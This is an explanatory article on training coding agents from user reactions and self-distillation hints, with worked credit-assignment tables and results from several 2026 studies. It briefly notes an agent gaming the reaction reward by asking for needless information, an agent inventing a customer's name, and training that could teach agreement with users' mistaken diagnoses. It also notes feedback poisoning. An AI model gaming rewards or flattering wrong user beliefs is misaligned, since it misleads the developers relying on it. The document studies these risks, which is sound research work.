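But as with star ratings, every turn that led to the result would share that one judgement. Although longer tasks make it easier to tell whether a session succeeded, they make it harder to tell which turns were responsible.

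They also fit poorly with a five-hour cycle. If a user returns after six hours, the feedback may be about a version that Cursor has already replaced. Jackson and colleagues say that training on such data is harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

Long sessions also raise the problem of how much to charge for effort. In simulated training, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty that grows more slowly as the session gets longer:

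$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}.$$

Here $x$ combines the number of turns, tool calls and tokens, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, an extra unit of effort adds a tenth as much penalty at $x = 99$ as at the start. This discourages wasted work on easy requests without penalizing persistence on a hard bug too heavily. But the first few steps add the most penalty, and in debugging the model often uses those steps to gather evidence.

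### A controlled test of credit from user replies

Cursor has not published a comparison of Composer trained with and without credit from user reactions. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for customer service agents. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, simulated the user and labeled its own reaction each time it replied. The agent never saw these labels.

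The researchers turned these labels into scores. Confirming a proposal, supplying requested information or ending a satisfied conversation gave the agent's preceding work +1. Challenging a proposal, asking for clarification or changing the goal gave it −1, and vague replies gave 0. Everything the agent did between two user messages received the advantage

$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,A_{\text{reaction}}.$$

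The first term is GRPO's usual advantage for the whole session. The second is calculated the same way, but compares the reaction's score with the scores at the same point in other sessions on the same task.

In the invented session, suppose the user runs the code after each turn and reports what happened. The session is the only success in a group of four, and at each turn two sessions in the group got +1 and two got −1.

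| Turn | User's reaction | Score | Outcome only | With reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: wrong guess about rounding | Says the totals are still wrong | −1 | 1.73 | 1.23 |
| 2: log line | Sends the requested output | +1 | 1.73 | 2.23 |
| 3: copy in the wrong place | Reports a newly failing test | −1 | 1.73 | 1.23 |
| 4: fix | Confirms that it works | +1 | 1.73 | 2.23 |

The log line now gets as much credit as the fix. If a failed session added the same log line and got the same reaction, the line's advantage would be −0.08 instead of −0.58, so the reaction would remove most of the misdirected penalty. The misplaced copy still gets no more credit than the wrong guess, because the user complained about both.

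The control used the same starting model, simulated user, data and training settings, but ignored the reactions. Zhao and colleagues trained each version three times and averaged the success rates over nine sets of tasks. Learning from the reactions raised the average from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8B model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14B model. The version that learned from reactions scored higher in every pair of runs.

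Most of the gain came from the two sets of telecom tasks. On one, the 14B model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6%. Without those two sets, the average gain was about 2.7 points for the 8B model and 0.4 points for the 14B model.

This pattern is encouraging for debugging because the telecom tasks resemble debugging. The agent has to find out why a customer's phone has no signal or slow data, and only the customer can change the settings and report what happens, so the next message often shows directly whether the last suggestion worked. In the airline and shop tasks, the agent does most of the work with its own tools, and the customer may not know whether an action was correct. The telecom results also improved even though the reinforcement learning included no telecom tasks.

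Zhao and colleagues tested whether any extra variation in credit would have helped. In a single run of the 8B model under each condition, correctly matched reactions gave an average success rate of 39.4%, compared with 34.7% for outcomes alone. Shifting the reactions by one segment lowered the rate to 33.9%, and randomizing whether they were positive or negative lowered it to 32.7%. The benefit appears to have depended on both whether the reaction was positive or negative and which work it followed.

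The scoring rule has a weakness similar to the one Cursor found. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn +1 by asking for information it doesn't need, if the user supplies it. This doesn't seem to have become a serious problem in their training. In a repeat run of the 8B model, replies that supplied requested information stayed at about 36% of the total, while confirmations rose from 26% to 37%. The final outcome still had more weight, which may have limited the incentive to ask needless questions.

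The labels are harder to replace because the simulated user knew the goal and labeled its own reactions, whereas a real developer writes only "still broken" or something less clear. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the method would work with labels inferred from such messages.

### Composer 2.5's written hints

A score can make the rounding edit less likely, but it doesn't specify what the policy should do instead. Cursor added a way to provide that information in its next model, Composer 2.5, which launched on 18 May 2026, as The Indian Express reported in *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

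Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a session with hundreds of tool calls, one of which asks for a tool that doesn't exist. The policy receives a "Tool not found" error and carries on. The mistake hardly affects the final reward, so the reward does little to discourage it. Cursor's remedy has four steps:

1. Choose the turn where the model should have behaved better.
2. Insert a short hint into the text the model read before that turn. In this example, the hint is a reminder that lists the available tools.
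3. Run the same model with the hint and record how its predictions change. The wrong tool becomes less likely and a valid one more likely. This hinted version is the *teacher*.
4. Train the model without the hint, the *student*, to match the teacher's predictions on that turn only.

The ordinary reward still applies to the whole session. The technique is a form of *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. Cursor's post refers to two research papers on the subject, according to TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026).

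Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message in place of a written hint. They show that one common version of this training is equivalent, on average, to giving each token $y_i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, h, y_{<i})}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $h$ is the added information and $y_{<i}$ is the reply up to that token. A token gets a negative advantage if the added information makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero if the information makes no difference.

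Suppose the hint for turn 1 of the invented session is "check for shared state first". Without the hint, the policy edits the rounding code 60% of the time and adds a log line 10% of the time, and the hint swaps these probabilities. The token that selects the rounding edit then gets a hint signal of $\log(0.1/0.6) = -1.79$. If this session was the one success in a group of four and the two signals have equal weight, the hint slightly more than cancels the +1.73 the token would get from uniform credit. The other three turns keep their usual credit.

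Matching the teacher's full set of predictions also raises the probability of the log line, even though the policy didn't write one at turn 1. A reward can directly reinforce only what the policy tried. A hint can therefore teach a policy to recover even if it almost never drops a wrong hypothesis on its own.

Cursor says it applied the method to behaviors ranging from coding style to communication. It doesn't report results without the hints, and Composer 2.5 also trained on harder tasks and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, so the model's improvement doesn't show how much the hints helped. Cursor's examples are also local mistakes with obvious corrections, which are easier to correct than a wrong hypothesis about a bug.

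### When the hint gives away the answer

The hint about shared state relies on knowledge of the real cause, since nothing in the bug report pointed to shared state. The student has to act without that knowledge. If every hint names the real cause, training may push the student, like µCode's policy, to attempt a fix before it has any evidence. A better hint would be "find out what is causing this before you edit", which the student could follow whatever the cause.

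In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much information to give the teacher. Their agents handled customer requests for a shop or bought products on a simulated website. In one version, the teacher read a complete successful session on the same task, recorded from another model, before scoring each of the student's turns. In their own method, HINT, the policy reads its finished session and writes a short diagnosis of each turn. The teacher receives that diagnosis, the turn's immediate result and the final outcome, but none of the later actions.

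The table shows the success rates of a 4B model. The last two rows are averages over three training runs, and the results for the other trained versions come from one run each.

| What the teacher sees | Customer service | Web shop |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2% | 21.8% |
| A complete successful session | 22.5% | 17.4% |
| The turn's immediate result | 30.4% | 37.5% |
| A diagnosis of the turn | 33.9% | 63.1% |
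| Diagnosis, immediate result and outcome (HINT) | 34.9% | 68.8% |
| No teacher: GRPO on outcomes | 33.2% | 65.0% |

Showing the teacher a full solution made the policy worse than no training, and the same happened with a 30B model. Liu and colleagues explain that the teacher rewarded the student for matching the session the teacher had been shown, even where the same action made no sense for the student. For example, a teacher shown a debugging session in which the log came first might reward copying the list at turn 1, before the student had any reason to do so.

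SWEET-RL worked well with a reference solution, perhaps because its reward model had first learned, from pairs of sessions, which replies led to better results.

HINT used one session per task and did slightly better than GRPO, which used eight. On customer service, it also took about half the computing time. HINT doesn't rely on differences between sessions, so it can learn from a task that the policy always fails. Using one session per task would also suit real users, whose requests normally get only one attempt.

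The diagnosis helped the teacher direct its correction at the decision that caused the error. In one case, the agent invented a customer's name instead of asking for it, and the search returned "user not found". A teacher that saw only this result mostly corrected the invented name, but with the diagnosis it corrected the decision to run the search. Across turns where the agent chose the wrong tool, the diagnosis raised the share of the correction that fell on the choice of tool from 2.2% to 37.6%. In debugging, too, an error message often shows where a fault appeared rather than where it began.

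One of the researchers checked 75 of the diagnoses and judged 58.6% correct, 9.3% partly correct, 17.3% wrong and 14.7% useless. Some of the faulty ones used information that became available only later, as the hint about shared state does. Others placed the mistake in the most recent turn when it had happened earlier. HINT tolerates such errors fairly well because a wrong diagnosis only shifts the teacher's predictions. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy to imitate the corrected actions directly, success on customer service fell to 29.1%.

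Other studies also favour feedback about the student's own attempt over a finished solution. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that a step-by-step critique beat a reference solution by 5.27 points. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which privileged information lowered reasoning models' scores by up to 17% in relative terms, and observes that a teacher model given the answer stops hesitating. In debugging, some of that hesitation consists of checking a diagnosis.

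Even ordinary feedback could cause this problem if the teacher receives it too early. Suppose the user replies to turn 2 with the log output, and a method like Kleine Buening and colleagues' uses that reply to score turn 2. The log shows that two requests share a list, so a teacher given the log will probably copy the list at once instead of adding a log line. Training would then make the log line less likely because it had revealed the cause. A written diagnosis can avoid this if its author recognises that the check was worthwhile and says so.

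It is also unclear how much students learn from the content of such information. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) found that models could improve without the correct reference solution, and that a solution to a different problem sometimes worked better on mathematics benchmarks. Some of the improvement may come from bringing out reasoning habits the model already had. A trainer could therefore test whether models learn debugging from hints by also trying hints written for other bugs, much as Gehring and colleagues did with random feedback.

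### Scores and hints from the same message: OpenClaw-RL

One of Cursor's two methods takes scores from users, and the other relies on hints written for selected turns. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) get both scores and hints from whatever follows a turn, whether a user's message or a tool's output. They built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

A separate judge model reads each turn and the response to it, scores the turn +1, 0 or −1, and decides whether the response contains a usable correction. If a user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns this into a hint, and the model given this hint becomes the teacher. "Thanks, that works" produces a score but no hint. Training adds the signal from the score to the signal from the teacher.

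In the invented session, the complaint that the totals are still wrong would give turn 1 a score of −1. The complaint contains no correction, so it would produce no hint, although this is the turn where one would help the policy most. The newly failing test after turn 3 might produce a hint about where to copy the list. HINT could produce a useful diagnosis of turn 1 because its author reads the whole session first, but it has to wait until the session ends.

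Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. Each had a style preference, such as homework answers without bold text or numbered lists. The table shows how many sessions passed before the assistant's first reply met the preference three times in a row, averaged over the three users.

| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each |
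|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system without training | 14.5 | 15.1 |

The combination worked best, and hints alone were slow because few messages contained a correction. With separate models, however, training was no faster than storing the user's preferences in memory. These preferences are also easy to recognise from a single reply, unlike a good debugging decision. Wang and colleagues did train an agent on software repairs, but they report only its success on its training tasks and did not test whether the hints helped.

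The quality of the hints made a large difference. For each correction, the judge writes three hints, and the system picks the one whose teacher agrees most with the student about which tokens are likely. With a 32B model, training took 12.5 sessions with this method, 16.1 with randomly chosen hints, and 15.8 with scores alone, so randomly chosen hints gave no benefit over scores alone.

This selection rule keeps training stable, but it favours hints that require only small changes. Training also adjusts only the student's four most likely tokens at each position. If the policy rarely starts a turn by adding a log line, the relevant token may not be among those four, and a hint to add one would have little direct effect. The method is probably better at refining the policy's existing habits than at teaching it to abandon a hypothesis it strongly favours.

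User corrections can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading or malicious feedback could poison a model that learns from it directly, and they call for stronger filtering. An honest mistake could do similar damage in debugging. If the user insisted after turn 1 that rounding must be the cause, the judge could turn this into a hint, and training would push the policy back towards the wrong hypothesis. Cursor tests each new version before shipping it, which should catch a general decline but could easily miss a habit of agreeing with users' mistaken diagnoses. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, says that most work using developers' feedback still relies on past logs. This is slower than Cursor's cycle but leaves more time to check a correction against the eventual fix.
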